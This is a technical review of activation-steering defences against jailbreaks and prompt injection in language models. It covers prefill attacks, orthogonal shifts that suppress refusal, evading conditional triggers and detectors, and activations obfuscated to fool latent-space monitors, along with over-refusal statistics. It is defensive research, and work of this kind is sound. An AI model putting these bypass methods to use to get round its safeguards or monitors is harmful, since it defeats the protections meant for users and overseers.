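The early part of the answer mattered most. Adding the harm direction to the first half restored refusal of 42% of harmful requests, about the same as adding it to the whole answer. Adding it to the second half restored refusal of only 6%, even at double the strength.

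Kwon also stopped the early part of the model's answer from attending to the prefilled words, which raised refusal from 3% to 24%. When the same amount of attention to other parts of the text was blocked instead, refusal was 1%. In the corresponding base model, blocking attention to the prefilled words reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%.

The base model had no trained refusal behaviour for the attack to suppress, so Kwon attributes most of the attack's effect to language models' general tendency to continue text consistently. The safety-trained model starts refusing again when the prefilled words influence it less. A prefill attack can therefore overcome refusal without first removing the signals that normally cause it. A steering vector can still help, but it has to outweigh the model's tendency to continue an answer that has already begun.

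### Prompts can reach an independent refusal direction

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues tried to produce a prompt that changes a refusal direction independent of the difference in means, which none of the studies above set out to do. They tested whether prompts could affect the first of their independent directions, or whether that direction mattered only when researchers edited the activations directly.

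Adding suffixes designed to suppress the refusal direction to harmful requests from JailbreakBench greatly reduced the activations' cosine similarity to that direction, and 36% of the attacks succeeded. Ablating the direction had a similar success rate.

Text can also move the model along at least one of the independent directions described earlier, so that direction isn't just an artefact of editing activations.

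The published results show only what happened to the independent direction. They don't include the activations' similarity to the difference-in-means direction before and after the attack, so the suffixes may have suppressed only the independent direction or both.

These attacks may have suppressed both directions. The suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied, which belongs to the same broad family, strongly suppressed the difference-in-means direction. Representational independence doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only ablation. A suffix changes many parts of the activation at once and could weaken both directions separately.

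The matching success rates don't show whether suppressing the independent direction was the whole cause. If it was, we would expect about the same success rate as from ablation, but a suffix that slightly weakened several signals could also succeed 36% of the time. There was also no comparison with ordinary suffixes, which may already suppress the independent direction as a side effect.

Wollschläger and colleagues also used a model without a steering vector. Their experiment shows that prompts can affect another refusal direction, but not that they can do so while leaving the difference-in-means direction unchanged. If the suffixes weakened that direction, steering could restore at least part of what they removed; otherwise, it would have to make up for the loss of a different signal.

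### When the model never registers the harm

A model can also answer a harmful request because it doesn't detect the harm. The request then triggers no refusal signal, so the attacker doesn't need to suppress one or find an orthogonal direction.

This can happen when the wording hides the harm, or when the harm depends on facts that aren't in the prompt. For example, a colleague or a stalker could ask when someone leaves work. If their prompts are identical, the model's activations are too, so no steering vector can distinguish the two cases.

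The code-based attack that Chua and colleagues studied came close to this case. Both signals were weak, and the prompts' activations resembled those of harmless prompts. But the harmfulness signal partly returned during the answer, so the model did detect some of the harm. If a question's harm depends entirely on who is asking, even the answer may look harmless.

A simple example shows why a fixed vector has trouble here. Suppose a model refuses whenever the component along $\hat{r}$ exceeds 3.

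| Prompt | Does the harm register? | Component without steering | With a dose of 2 | With a dose of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Yes | 5 | 7, refuses | 9, refuses |
| Jailbreak that partly suppresses refusal | Yes | 1.5 | 3.5, refuses | 5.5, refuses |
| Jailbreak that fully suppresses refusal | Yes | 0 | 2, answers | 4, refuses |
| Harmful request that looks harmless to the model | No | 0 | 2, answers | 4, refuses |
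| Harmless request | No | 0 | 2, answers | 4, refuses |

The smaller dose stops the jailbreak that only partly suppresses refusal. The larger one stops every attack, but it also makes the model refuse the harmless request. The last three prompts start with the same refusal component, so in this example no fixed dose can make the model refuse some of them and answer the others.

A defence that also measured harmfulness could still catch a jailbreak that fully suppresses refusal, because the model still represents the request as harmful. It would miss a harmful request that the model represents as harmless. Adding a second refusal direction to the vector wouldn't fix this, because the failure is in how the model represents harm.

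## When does a shift orthogonal to the vector defeat a fixed steering defence?

A shift orthogonal to the steering vector remains after the vector is added, but it doesn't necessarily defeat the defence. It does so if it lowers refusal by more than the vector can restore at an acceptable strength, or if it changes another feature that blocks the vector's effect. The defence also fails if the model's answer is determined at a layer or token that the vector doesn't influence.

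### A toy model

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and the model refuses when

$$0.8x + 0.6y > 1$$

We call the left-hand side the refusal score. The steering vector points along $x$, so a dose of $\alpha$ adds $\alpha$ to $x$ and $0.8\alpha$ to the score, without changing $y$.

A harmful prompt at (2, 1) scores 2.2, so the model refuses it. A jailbreak then moves the activation to (2, -2). This shift is orthogonal to the vector and lowers the score to 0.4, so the model answers. But any steering dose above 0.75 restores refusal, even though $y$ stays at -2.

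The dose also has to be low enough that the model still answers harmless prompts. A harmless prompt at (0, 0.5) scores 0.3, and the model refuses it once the dose exceeds 0.875. The usable range is therefore 0.75 to 0.875.

If a stronger attack moves the harmful prompt to (2, -3), the score falls to -0.2 and the dose has to exceed 1.5. No dose can stop this attack without also making the model refuse the harmless prompt.

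| Prompt | Position | Score without steering | Dose of 0.8 | Dose of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | (2, 1) | 2.2, refuses | 2.84, refuses | 3.48, refuses |
| Weaker attack | (2, -2) | 0.4, answers | 1.04, refuses | 1.68, refuses |
| Stronger attack | (2, -3) | -0.2, answers | 0.44, answers | 1.08, refuses |
| Harmless request | (0, 0.5) | 0.3, answers | 0.94, answers | 1.58, refuses |

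### In a linear model, orthogonality gives the attacker no advantage

The same reasoning works with any number of coordinates. Suppose the model refuses when $w^{\top}h > b$, where $w$ is a vector of length 1. Steering along $\hat{r}$ adds $\alpha\,w^{\top}\hat{r}$ to every score. If the defender wants the model to keep answering a harmless prompt with score $s_0$, the largest acceptable dose is

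$$\alpha_{\max} = \frac{b - s_0}{w^{\top}\hat{r}}$$

At that dose, an attacked prompt with score $s_A$ ends up at $s_A + b - s_0$. This exceeds $b$ only if $s_A > s_0$. An acceptable dose can therefore stop the attack only if the attacked prompt still scores higher than the harmless one. In the toy model, the weaker attack scores 0.4, above the harmless prompt's 0.3, and the stronger one scores -0.2.

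The steering vector's direction doesn't appear in this condition. Steering every prompt in a linear model is equivalent to lowering the refusal threshold, so it can't change the order of prompts by score. Moving the harmful prompt directly against the vector, to (-0.25, 1), would also give it a score of 0.4, and stopping the attack would take the same dose. That shift would be shorter than the orthogonal one, 2.25 instead of 3.

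The vector's direction does affect how far an attacker has to push. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity between $w$ and $\hat{r}$. A dose of $\alpha$ adds $c\alpha$ to the score, while an orthogonal shift of length $L$ lowers it by at most $L\sqrt{1-c^2}$. Cancelling the dose therefore takes a shift of length

$$L = \frac{c}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}\,\alpha$$

This is 0.31 times the dose if $c$ is 0.3, 1.33 times if $c$ is 0.8, and 7 times if $c$ is 0.99. If the vector matches $w$ exactly, orthogonal shifts have no effect on refusal. A better estimate of the refusal direction therefore makes orthogonal attacks harder, at least in a linear model.

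Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found that how a developer estimates the direction can matter a lot. In Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, a direction computed from what attention adds at a layer worked as a defence, while one computed from the residual stream made the model's output degenerate. Many other studies have steered successfully with residual-stream directions, so this result may depend on the details of the method.

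### How wide is the window in real models?

The range of workable steering doses depends on which jailbreaks the defender wants to stop and which harmless prompts the model has to keep answering. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, measured the dose needed to restore refusal in Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. The dose rose almost linearly with how far a prompt's activation lay against the refusal direction. Some harmless prompts also lay on that side, which is one reason *AdaSteer* varies the dose by prompt instead of fixing it.

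The near-linear relationship is mildly reassuring for a defender. If orthogonal shifts had strongly affected refusal, an activation's position along the refusal direction would have been a poor guide to how much steering it needed. However, the researchers studied known kinds of jailbreak, and a new one could behave differently.

A model may refuse some harmless prompts even without steering. Kwon found that an unsteered model refused 59% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, although its average harm score for them was only 0.23. A defender has to accept some over-refusal on prompts like these, and any positive steering dose would probably increase it.

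Models that reason before answering may have a narrower range of usable steering doses. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) suggests that a single direction separates refusal from general capabilities less cleanly in these models than in ordinary chat models. If so, each unit of dose would do more damage to their other abilities.

Even without harmless prompts to protect, a defender couldn't keep increasing the steering strength. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved that, in a simplified language model, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls as steering strength grows. Where the peak falls depends on the prompt, so the best strength for one prompt may be too weak or too strong for another. Tests on eleven real models showed the same pattern, but those tests used concepts such as joy, evil and coding, not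 refusal.

### When another feature blocks the vector

In the linear model, a large enough dose can always restore refusal, whatever it does to harmless prompts. That changes if one feature controls how much another counts. Suppose instead that the model refuses when

$$x \cdot \max(0, y) > 1$$

The expression $\max(0, y)$ equals $y$ when $y$ is positive and zero otherwise. The plain harmful prompt at (2, 1) scores 2, so the model refuses it.

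If an attack lowers $y$ to 0.4, the score falls to 0.8 and a dose above 0.5 restores refusal. If it lowers $y$ to 0.1, the dose must exceed 8. If it lowers $y$ to zero or below, the score stays at zero however much $x$ increases.

The attack succeeds well before that point if the defender also needs the model to answer the harmless prompt at (0, 0.5), which it refuses at doses above 2. When $y$ falls to 0.25, stopping the attack also takes a dose above 2, so any dose that stops it makes the model refuse the harmless prompt.

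Here orthogonality does help the attacker. The defender can undo an attack on $x$ by adding $x$ back, but the vector never changes $y$.

#### A possible example in real models

Zhong and Li (2026) report a similar result in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*. They extracted a direction for a compliant persona by contrasting prompts that encouraged compliance with prompts that discouraged it. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was -0.18 in Llama-3.1 8B and -0.28 in Qwen2.5 7B. They then added the persona direction to the models' activations while the models processed 313 harmful requests, and tried several ways to restore refusal. The table gives refusal rates in per cent.

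| What the researchers changed | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.4 | 69.0 |
| Added the persona direction | 1.6 | 31.9 |
| Also added the refusal direction at an earlier layer | 2.6 | 23.0 |
| Also added the refusal direction at one later layer | 42.8 | 69.6 |
| Also added the refusal direction at two later layers | 65.5 | 70.0 |
| Added the persona direction, then erased it at a later layer | 85.9 | 75.7 |
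| Added the persona direction, then erased a random direction at a later layer | 1.6 | 32.3 |

Zhong and Li conclude that the persona direction blocks the model from expressing a refusal signal it has already computed. This would explain why adding more of the refusal direction beforehand didn't help.

The failure of the earlier addition is weaker evidence than it looks. Llama stopped refusing but gave almost no harmful help. One automated judge rated 98% of these answers unsafe, while another put attack success at 0.8%, down from 7% with the persona direction alone. Zhong and Li acknowledge that adding the refusal direction early may cause a separate kind of failure. Even the persona direction alone made 56% of Llama's answers incoherent, so the model produced far less usable harmful content than the drop in refusal suggests.

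Zhong and Li also emphasize that erasing the persona direction restored Llama's refusal rate to 96.8%. But they erased it at the same layer where they had added it, which mostly cancels the addition. The 85.9% in the table is more informative because some layers had already processed the change before the direction was erased.

The later additions fully restored Qwen's original refusal rate and much of Llama's, so the persona direction didn't completely block the vector. Llama might have needed a stronger addition, or the persona direction might have limited the vector's effect at any strength. Testing a range of strengths, and measuring how many harmless prompts the model refuses at each one, would help distinguish these explanations. The researchers added the persona shift directly, so it's also unclear whether a prompt could produce it.

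#### Is there a single switch for refusal?

Refusal would be easier for an attacker to bypass if one component switched it on. Frank (2026) looked for such components in *How Alignment Routes*, using politically sensitive prompts and harmful requests on Qwen3 8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B. In each model, an attention head in a middle layer seemed to trigger a refusal signal that later heads strengthened. Disabling the trigger head weakened the contribution of 10 of the 14 later heads tested across the three models.

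But disabling the trigger head had little effect on behaviour. In a small test, Phi-4-mini still refused all 30 requests without that head, and 18 of 30 after Frank disabled 26 heads. Refusal in this model therefore doesn't depend on a single head, although many heads could still respond to one direction in the activations.

### When the vector acts at the wrong layer or token

A steering vector can only affect computations that come after it. If a developer adds it at layer 20, it can't change what the first 19 layers compute for the same token. If the developer adds it only while the model writes its answer, it can't change how the model processed the prompt.

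Suppose layer 12 determines whether the model will refuse and stores the result in $y$, and later layers read only $y$. Then adding any amount of $x$ at layer 20 has no effect on refusal. Real models are unlikely to separate $x$ and $y$ so completely, because the residual stream carries the added vector to the output. But a vector added in a late layer may change the wording of an answer more than its content, which is why Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers from their search.

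Adding the vector at too early a layer can also fail, because later layers can cancel its effect and the jailbreak may produce its main shift only after that layer. The vector would then still be present in the residual stream but might no longer determine whether the model refuses.

The choice of which tokens receive the vector matters in the same way. In a prefill attack, for example, the attacker writes the first words of the answer, so a vector added only to the prompt's tokens acts before the model reads those words. A defender can add the vector at several layers and at every token to cover more attacks, but each addition also affects harmless prompts and may force the defender to scale the vector down.

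### How real models differ from the toy models

The toy models keep $x$ and $y$ separate, but ablation tests in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* showed that directions orthogonal at one layer can interact at later ones. This interaction can help either the attack or the defence. Suppose a later layer adds half of $x$ to $y$ before the model computes $x \cdot \max(0, y)$. The attack that moved the activation to (2, -2) previously succeeded at every dose, but a dose above 2.45 now restores refusal because the vector also raises $y$. Over-refusal also gets worse, since the model now refuses the harmless prompt at any dose above 1.

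Real models also normalize the residual stream to a standard size before each attention and MLP step, so later layers respond to the relative sizes of its components. A shift along an irrelevant third direction can therefore weaken the refusal signal that later layers receive, even though it leaves $x$ and $y$ unchanged.

An irrelevant shift would have to be large compared with the whole activation to work this way, and it would also dilute the effect of the dose. Normalization also limits very large doses. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as the dose grows, the model's output eventually depends only on the steering vector and not on the prompt, so the model can't treat harmful and harmless prompts differently.

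The fixed weights of 0.8 and 0.6 are another simplification. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) reports that MLPs tend to push toward refusal on both harmful and harmless prompts, while some attention heads do so mainly on harmful ones. Attention's contribution therefore depends on the prompt, and a jailbreak could change both the signals and how the model combines them.

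### Always-on and triggered steering

So far, the defender has added the vector to every prompt, but a triggered defence adds it only when a detector classifies the prompt as harmful. The defender can then use a larger dose, because harmless prompts that don't trigger the detector are unaffected. In the first toy model, a triggered dose of 2 would stop the stronger attack without making the model refuse the harmless prompt.

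Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a method of this kind called CAST. It uses a second vector, $c$, to detect harmful prompts:

$$h' = h + f(h)\,\alpha v, \qquad f(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $v$ is the refusal vector, $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the part of the activation along $c$, and $\theta$ is the threshold. For some layers, CAST instead adds the vector when the similarity is below the threshold.

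In Qwen1.5 1.8B, CAST raised refusal of harmful prompts from 45.8% to 90.7%, while refusal of harmless ones rose only from 0% to 2.2%. Adding the vector to every prompt made the model refuse harmful and harmless prompts alike.

The advantage is smaller when harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. *PatchBench* started with harmful requests that each model had answered, then tested variants of those requests, along with harmless prompts that had similar wording or structure. The table gives the results in per cent.

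| Model | Always-on: harmful refused | Always-on: harmless answered | CAST: harmful refused | CAST: harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 95.6 | 66.8 | 82.5 | 82.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 89.9 | 63.2 | 67.5 | 91.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 88.4 | 47.8 | 81.5 | 70.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.1 | 28.4 | 58.5 | 76.8 |

CAST preserved more harmless answers in every model but also missed more harmful prompts. None of these prompts was designed to avoid the detector.

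#### Avoiding the trigger

A triggered defence gives an attacker another way to succeed. Let $m$ be the share of attacks that the detector misses, $u$ the attack success rate when the vector is off, and $s$ the rate when it's on. Then

$$\text{attack success rate} = m\,u + (1-m)\,s$$

For example, suppose an attack succeeds 60% of the time without the vector and 5% with it. If the detector misses 10% of attempts, the overall success rate is 10.5%. If it misses half of them, the rate is 32.5%, even though the steering vector works as well as before. An attacker who avoids the detector still has to overcome the model's ordinary refusal.

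An orthogonal shift can also switch off CAST's trigger, which depends on the absolute cosine similarity between $h$ and $c$, leaving aside a non-linear adjustment that Lee and colleagues use in practice. A shift orthogonal to $c$ lowers this similarity without changing the component along $c$. If CAST adds the steering vector only when the similarity is above a threshold, a large enough shift turns the defence off. If CAST instead adds the vector when the similarity is below the threshold, the same shift makes the trigger more likely to fire.

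Replacing the on-off trigger with a gradual one doesn't remove this weakness. Sheng and colleagues use a learned matrix to compute the steering vector from the activation, so that harmless prompts receive almost no steering. A jailbreak whose activation resembles a harmless prompt's could also receive almost no steering.

Bosco and Srinivasan argue that an attack can bypass a defence that acts on a fixed subspace, but that a defence triggered by a detector has no fixed subspace to bypass. Their detector weakens this argument because it is a linear probe, which measures activations along one fixed direction. They also found that their triggered vector did no better than giving a standard refusal whenever the same detector fired. The protection came from the detector, so an attacker who could evade it would have little need to bypass the steering vector. In a model without attention, the detector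 caught all 100 prompts optimized to get past the defence, but the same kind of attack weakened the detector in a transformer.

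## How do fixed steering defences perform against unfamiliar and adaptive attacks?

A fixed refusal vector can stop nearly every jailbreak in a standard test, including kinds its developer never used. In the clearest example, however, the steering strength that achieved this also ruined the model for ordinary work. Defences that adjust the strength for each prompt avoid most of that damage, but one of them did much worse against attack families missing from its training data. The closest test of an attacker who has the exact vector involved prompt injection, not refusal.

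### A plain vector against seven unfamiliar attacks

Sheng and colleagues tested their learned steering defence, AlphaSteer, alongside a plain steering vector applied to every prompt. They built the vector from ordinary harmful requests, some refused and some answered, without using any of the seven kinds of jailbreak in the test. These included role-play, suffixes found by automated search, encoded requests and automatic rewriting. The table gives percentages, with the jailbreak rates averaged over the seven attacks.

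| Measure and defence | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks blocked, no defence | 49 | 21 | 25 |
| Jailbreaks blocked, plain vector | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Jailbreaks blocked, AlphaSteer | 93 | 97 | 98 |
| Harmless prompts answered, no defence | 92 | 97 | 82 |
| Harmless prompts answered, plain vector | 4 | 72 | 6 |
| Harmless prompts answered, AlphaSteer | 91 | 96 | 79 |
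| School maths problems solved, no defence | 81 | 96 | 79 |
| School maths problems solved, plain vector | 65 | 1 | 0 |
| School maths problems solved, AlphaSteer | 84 | 95 | 79 |

Any changes these attacks made in directions orthogonal to the vector weren't enough to overcome the steering, but the steering was far too strong for real use. The harmless XSTest prompts are a hard test of over-refusal, but the maths problems are not.

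Some of the blocked attacks may also have produced nonsense instead of refusals. Steered Qwen still answered 72% of the harmless prompts but solved only 1% of the maths problems, so its output had probably broken down. The automated judge could only label a response to a jailbreak as a rejection or a success, and might well have labelled an incoherent answer a rejection.

### AdaSteer reads two directions and edits along one

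Zhao and colleagues' *AdaSteer* uses two directions to set the steering strength for each prompt. The refusal direction $d_R$ is the average activation for harmful prompts that the model refused, minus the average for harmful prompts that it answered. The harmfulness direction $d_H$ is the average for harmless prompts that the model answered, minus the average for harmful prompts that it answered. Moving an activation along $d_H$ therefore makes it more like the activations for harmless prompts.

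Let $p_R$ and $p_H$ be an activation's positions along these directions, measured from the average answered harmful prompt. AdaSteer computes

$$h' = h + \lambda_r v_R + \lambda_c v_H, \qquad \lambda_r = w_r p_R + b_r, \qquad \lambda_c = w_c p_H + b_c$$

The vector $v_R$ is $d_R$, and its strength $\lambda_r$ grows as the activation lies further in the direction opposite refusal. The other term pushes the model back toward answering and grows as the activation looks more harmless.

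AdaSteer also measures a prompt's position along a harmfulness direction, because position along the refusal direction doesn't separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts. Among prompts that Llama-3.1 8B answered, the seven kinds of jailbreak averaged between -75 and -26 on the refusal direction, while three sets of harmless prompts averaged between -51 and -41. On the harmfulness direction, the jailbreaks averaged between -26 and -13 and the harmless prompts between 6 and 18.

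The paper defines $v_H$ as $d_R\,(d_R^{\top}d_H)$, which is just a multiple of the refusal direction. If we write $k$ for the number $d_R^{\top}d_H$, the whole edit becomes

$$h' = h + (\lambda_r + k\lambda_c)\,d_R$$

Like a plain steering vector, AdaSteer leaves an orthogonal shift in place. It can respond to the shift only by changing the steering strength. If a jailbreak moved the activation along $d_H$ until it looked harmless, AdaSteer would push the model toward answering.

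#### Results

AdaSteer raised the average share of jailbreaks blocked from 45% to 92% in Llama-3.1 8B, from 41% to 92% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 30% to 86% in Gemma-2 9B. (The 45% is the average of the seven rates in the paper, which gives that average as 38%.) The share of harmless prompts answered rose slightly in Llama and Gemma but fell from 95% to 91% in Qwen. AdaSteer's weakest result was against encoded requests on Gemma, a quarter of which still succeeded.

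Most of the protection comes from ordinary refusal steering whose strength varies. When Zhao and colleagues removed the term that pushes toward answering, Llama and Qwen blocked about as many jailbreaks as before, and Gemma blocked more. But the share of harmless prompts answered fell from 98% to 74% in Llama and from 91% to 80% in Qwen.

It's hard to tell how unfamiliar the attacks were. Zhao and colleagues fitted the dose formulas on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then adjusted them with a small development set of jailbreaks. That set didn't overlap with the test data, but different prompts can still use the same kinds of attack.

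The published figures also don't show whether AdaSteer or AlphaSteer is better. The two papers tested the same three models and shared six of their seven attacks, but their results for the undefended models are very different. Without a defence, Qwen2.5 7B blocked one role-play attack 92% of the time in the AdaSteer paper and 25% of the time in the AlphaSteer paper, so the prompts or the judging must have differed a great deal.

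### AlphaSteer amounts to a fixed vector with a learned dose

AlphaSteer steers with a learned matrix, $\Delta$:

$$h' = h + \lambda\Delta h$$

Sheng and colleagues want $\Delta h$ to be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector $r$ for harmful ones. To achieve the first, they look for the null space of the harmless activations, which is the set of directions in which those activations have no component. A matrix that acts only on those directions returns zero for every harmless prompt in the sample.

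The activations from about 14,000 harmless prompts probably have some component along every direction. Sheng and colleagues therefore use the 60% of directions along which these activations are weakest, so harmless prompts receive a little steering instead of none. Within this constraint, they choose the matrix that best maps 2,000 harmful prompts to $r$.

Every harmful prompt has the same target, so the formula for the best matrix simplifies. The target matrix is $r$ repeated in every column, and the solution is that matrix multiplied by others on its right. The result can only be $r$ times a row of numbers:

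$$\Delta = r g^{\top}, \qquad h' = h + \lambda\,(g^{\top}h)\,r$$

At each layer, AlphaSteer always steers along $r$, scaled by a single number, $g^{\top}h$. That number should be near 0 for harmless prompts and near 1 for harmful ones. If it is 0.2 for a new jailbreak, the model gets a fifth of the intended steering.

An attacker can succeed by lowering the reading that sets the steering strength or by overcoming steering at full strength. The plain vector's results suggest that full-strength steering is hard to overcome, so the reading is probably easier to attack. AlphaSteer's worst result is consistent with this. It blocked 63% of encoded requests on Llama-3.1 8B, while the plain vector blocked all of them.

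*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano et al., 2024) found that a model can produce harmful output while its activations look benign to monitors. A defence that uses a monitor to decide how strongly to steer could have the same weakness.

### AlphaSteer on attack families it hadn't seen

Sheng and colleagues describe all seven of their test attacks as strictly unseen during training. Of their 2,000 harmful training prompts, 1,000 came from a large jailbreak benchmark and 280 from another safety dataset, but the researchers excluded the seven attack families and the original harmful questions. They also checked that the training and test prompts shared little wording. This rules out simple memorization, but prompts with different wording can still change a model's activations in similar ways.

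Chen and colleagues ran a stricter test on Mistral v2 7B. They fitted AlphaSteer to one family of attacks, then to two, three and all six, and tested every version on all six families. The table gives average percentage scores from StrongREJECT, an automated measure of how harmful the answers are. An answer can receive partial credit, so these scores aren't attack success rates.

| Families used for fitting | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | Few-shot |
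|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 8.8 | 35.8 | 27.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 | 18.8 |
| GCG, AutoDAN | 8.1 | 1.9 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 16.7 |
| GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz | 8.4 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 35.7 | 36.7 | 16.4 |
| All six | 8.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.8 |

When Chen and colleagues included only GCG attacks in the training data, the five unseen attack families had an average score of 32.3. Each family's score fell sharply once they added that family to the training data, but changed little when they added others. PAIR's score, for example, fell from 38.5 to 35.7 after they added two other families, then to 7.8 after they added PAIR itself.

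The last step added three families at once, so it doesn't show how closely related an example has to be to an attack to protect against it. PAIR and TAP both use a language model to revise the prompt repeatedly, so fitting AlphaSteer to one might have protected against the other.

Chen and colleagues conclude that supervised steering mostly memorizes corrections for the jailbreaks it was trained on. They tested AlphaSteer as a rival to their own defence, on a model that Sheng and colleagues hadn't used, but poor tuning is unlikely to explain the result because AlphaSteer worked well when all six families were included. The two groups more likely disagree because Sheng and colleagues trained on a broad mixture of harmful prompts, while Chen and colleagues deliberately started with a narrow one.

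The result should worry a defender who expects new kinds of attack, but it isn't evidence of an orthogonal bypass. The held-out attacks may have succeeded because AlphaSteer applied too little steering, or because they still worked with steering at full strength. Measuring $g^{\top}h$ on these attacks, then rerunning them with steering forced to full strength, would distinguish the two explanations.

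### An attack optimized against the detector

Bosco and Srinivasan assumed an adaptive attacker who can optimize prompts against the defence's harm detector but can't change the detector or the model. They tested the triggered vector described in the previous section on Falcon-Mamba 7B, a model without attention.

The defence reduced the success rate of an attack written in ordinary language from 98% to 5%. A suffix optimized to get past the defence succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 15% for suffix attacks without the defence. The second test was not demanding, since suffix attacks already failed 85% of the time against the undefended model.

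Unfamiliar content also made harm harder to detect, even when nobody was trying to evade detection. When Bosco and Srinivasan left the hardest category of XSTest out of a harm probe's training data, the probe's AUC on that category was 0.78, compared with about 1.00 on prompts matched for wording and structure.

### An attacker who has the exact vector

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) tests a defence against a much stronger attacker. The attack is prompt injection, in which an AI agent retrieves a web page, email or other document containing instructions and follows them as if they came from its user. The defence tries to stop the model from treating retrieved text as instructions, rather than to make it refuse harmful requests from the user.

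The method is otherwise close to refusal steering. For each of five open models with 8 to 106 billion parameters, Russinovich compared episodes in which the model followed an embedded instruction with episodes in which it resisted, and took the difference in means $\hat{d}$. He required each direction to pass a causal test on new episodes: subtracting it had to make the model follow fewer injections, and adding it had to make the model follow more. (One model already followed every injection, so he could test only subtraction.)

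The test was necessary because another direction separated the attacks cleanly but steering with it had no effect, leaving attack success at 29.9% compared with 30.3%.

CounterSteer then applies the same edit to every token of retrieved text at a few chosen layers:

$$h' = \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{h - \alpha\sigma\hat{d}}{\lVert h - \alpha\sigma\hat{d}\rVert}$$

$\alpha\sigma$ is the steering strength, and the rest of the formula restores the activation's original length. The defence doesn't use a detector to trigger steering, so an attacker has no trigger to avoid. In a pilot, this fixed vector also did better than AlphaSteer.

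CounterSteer has one large advantage over refusal steering, which is that it never edits the user's own request. A refusal vector has to act on that request, so every increase in steering strength also makes the model worse for harmless users. CounterSteer still reduces performance when the model must reason about steered text. When Russinovich put test questions inside a steered passage, gpt-oss-20b's multiple-choice accuracy fell by 10.8 percentage points and its performance on an instruction-following test fell by 15.2 points.

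On a standard set of agent tasks, CounterSteer reduced the rate of successful injections from 47.5% to 7.9% in gpt-oss-20b and from 48.9% to 7.2% in Qwen3 30B. The stronger attacks in the next table all targeted gpt-oss-20b.

| Attack | Successes without the defence | Successes with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of human-written attacks from a public contest | 128 of 2,052 | 0 of 2,052 |
| Automated rewriting against the live defence, six rounds | 67.3% | 17.5% |
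| Gradient search using the attacker's own estimate of the vector | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Gradient search using the exact vector and dose | 22 of 52 | 2 of 52 |
| Search over wordings, to alter the arguments of a legitimate tool call | 18 of 18 | 13 of 18 |

The replayed attacks had all succeeded in the contest, but only 6% worked on this model even without the defence. Nobody adapted them to CounterSteer, so the zero success rate mainly shows that the defence stops known attacks.

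Automated rewriting did adapt, and it succeeded about a quarter as often with the defence as without it. Most of the remaining successes didn't depend on adaptation, since the starting versions already succeeded 14.7% of the time and six rounds of rewriting added only 2.8 percentage points. Russinovich didn't test more than six rounds.

The attacker's estimate of the vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.975 with the real one, because the models and the recipe are public. Keeping the vector secret would therefore do little to protect a defence like this. Even with the exact vector, the gradient search succeeded in only 2 of 52 episodes (95% confidence interval 1% to 13%).

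### Why a failed gradient attack is weak evidence

A gradient search for an attack can fail because no successful prompt exists, or because the search is bad at finding one. Let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that a working attack exists, and $q$ the probability that the search would find it if it did. After the search fails, the probability that a working attack exists is

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}$$

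If the probability $p$ that a working attack exists is 80%, and the search would find an existing attack 90% of the time, a failed search lowers the probability to 29%. If the search would find an existing attack only 20% of the time, a failed search lowers it to 76%.

Some evidence suggests that $q$ was low here. On the undefended model, injections with the suffixes optimized using the exact vector succeeded in 22 of 52 episodes, while the same injections without a suffix succeeded in 26. This doesn't prove that the search was poor, because it had optimized the suffixes for the defended model, but the suffixes clearly weren't powerful attacks in general.

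In attacks on tool arguments, gradient searches against the defended model never did better than an ordinary injection. Russinovich attributes this to how he constructed the attack, not to the robustness of the defence. A much simpler search, which only tried different wordings and observed the output, altered the arguments in 13 of 18 samples. Testing with gradient attacks alone might therefore have made the defence seem secure.

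(The paper's abstract says that this kind of attack is "only partially resisted (13 of 18)", which is easy to misread. The attack succeeded on 13 samples, and the defence held on 5.)

The wording search drew on much the same range of wordings as the examples used to build the vector, so it is a weak test of unfamiliar ones. When the attacker used the same search to make the agent call a different tool, the attack succeeded on only 3 of 18 samples. CounterSteer therefore did much better against this kind of injection than against another.

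### A decision that appears only during the answer

Russinovich traced the difference to when the model's decision becomes detectable. He trained linear probes to predict whether an attack on a tool argument would succeed. Their AUC was 0.53, close to chance, on the injected text and no better at the other positions he examined before the answer began. It rose to 0.82–0.90 as the model wrote the altered argument.

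In the successful attacks, the model first quoted the injected sentence in its reasoning and later adopted it. A vector applied only to the retrieved text can't directly change that reasoning, although the model still reads the steered text as it writes. This resembles the earlier case of a vector that acts on the wrong tokens.

Moving the vector didn't solve the problem. Russinovich found a direction at the point where the model writes the argument and steered along it throughout the answer, using the largest dose at which the model could still do its task. On a separate set of 65 samples, 4 attacks succeeded with this steering and 5 without it. In the wording search, steering both the retrieved text and the answer left 11 of 18 samples vulnerable, compared with 13 before.

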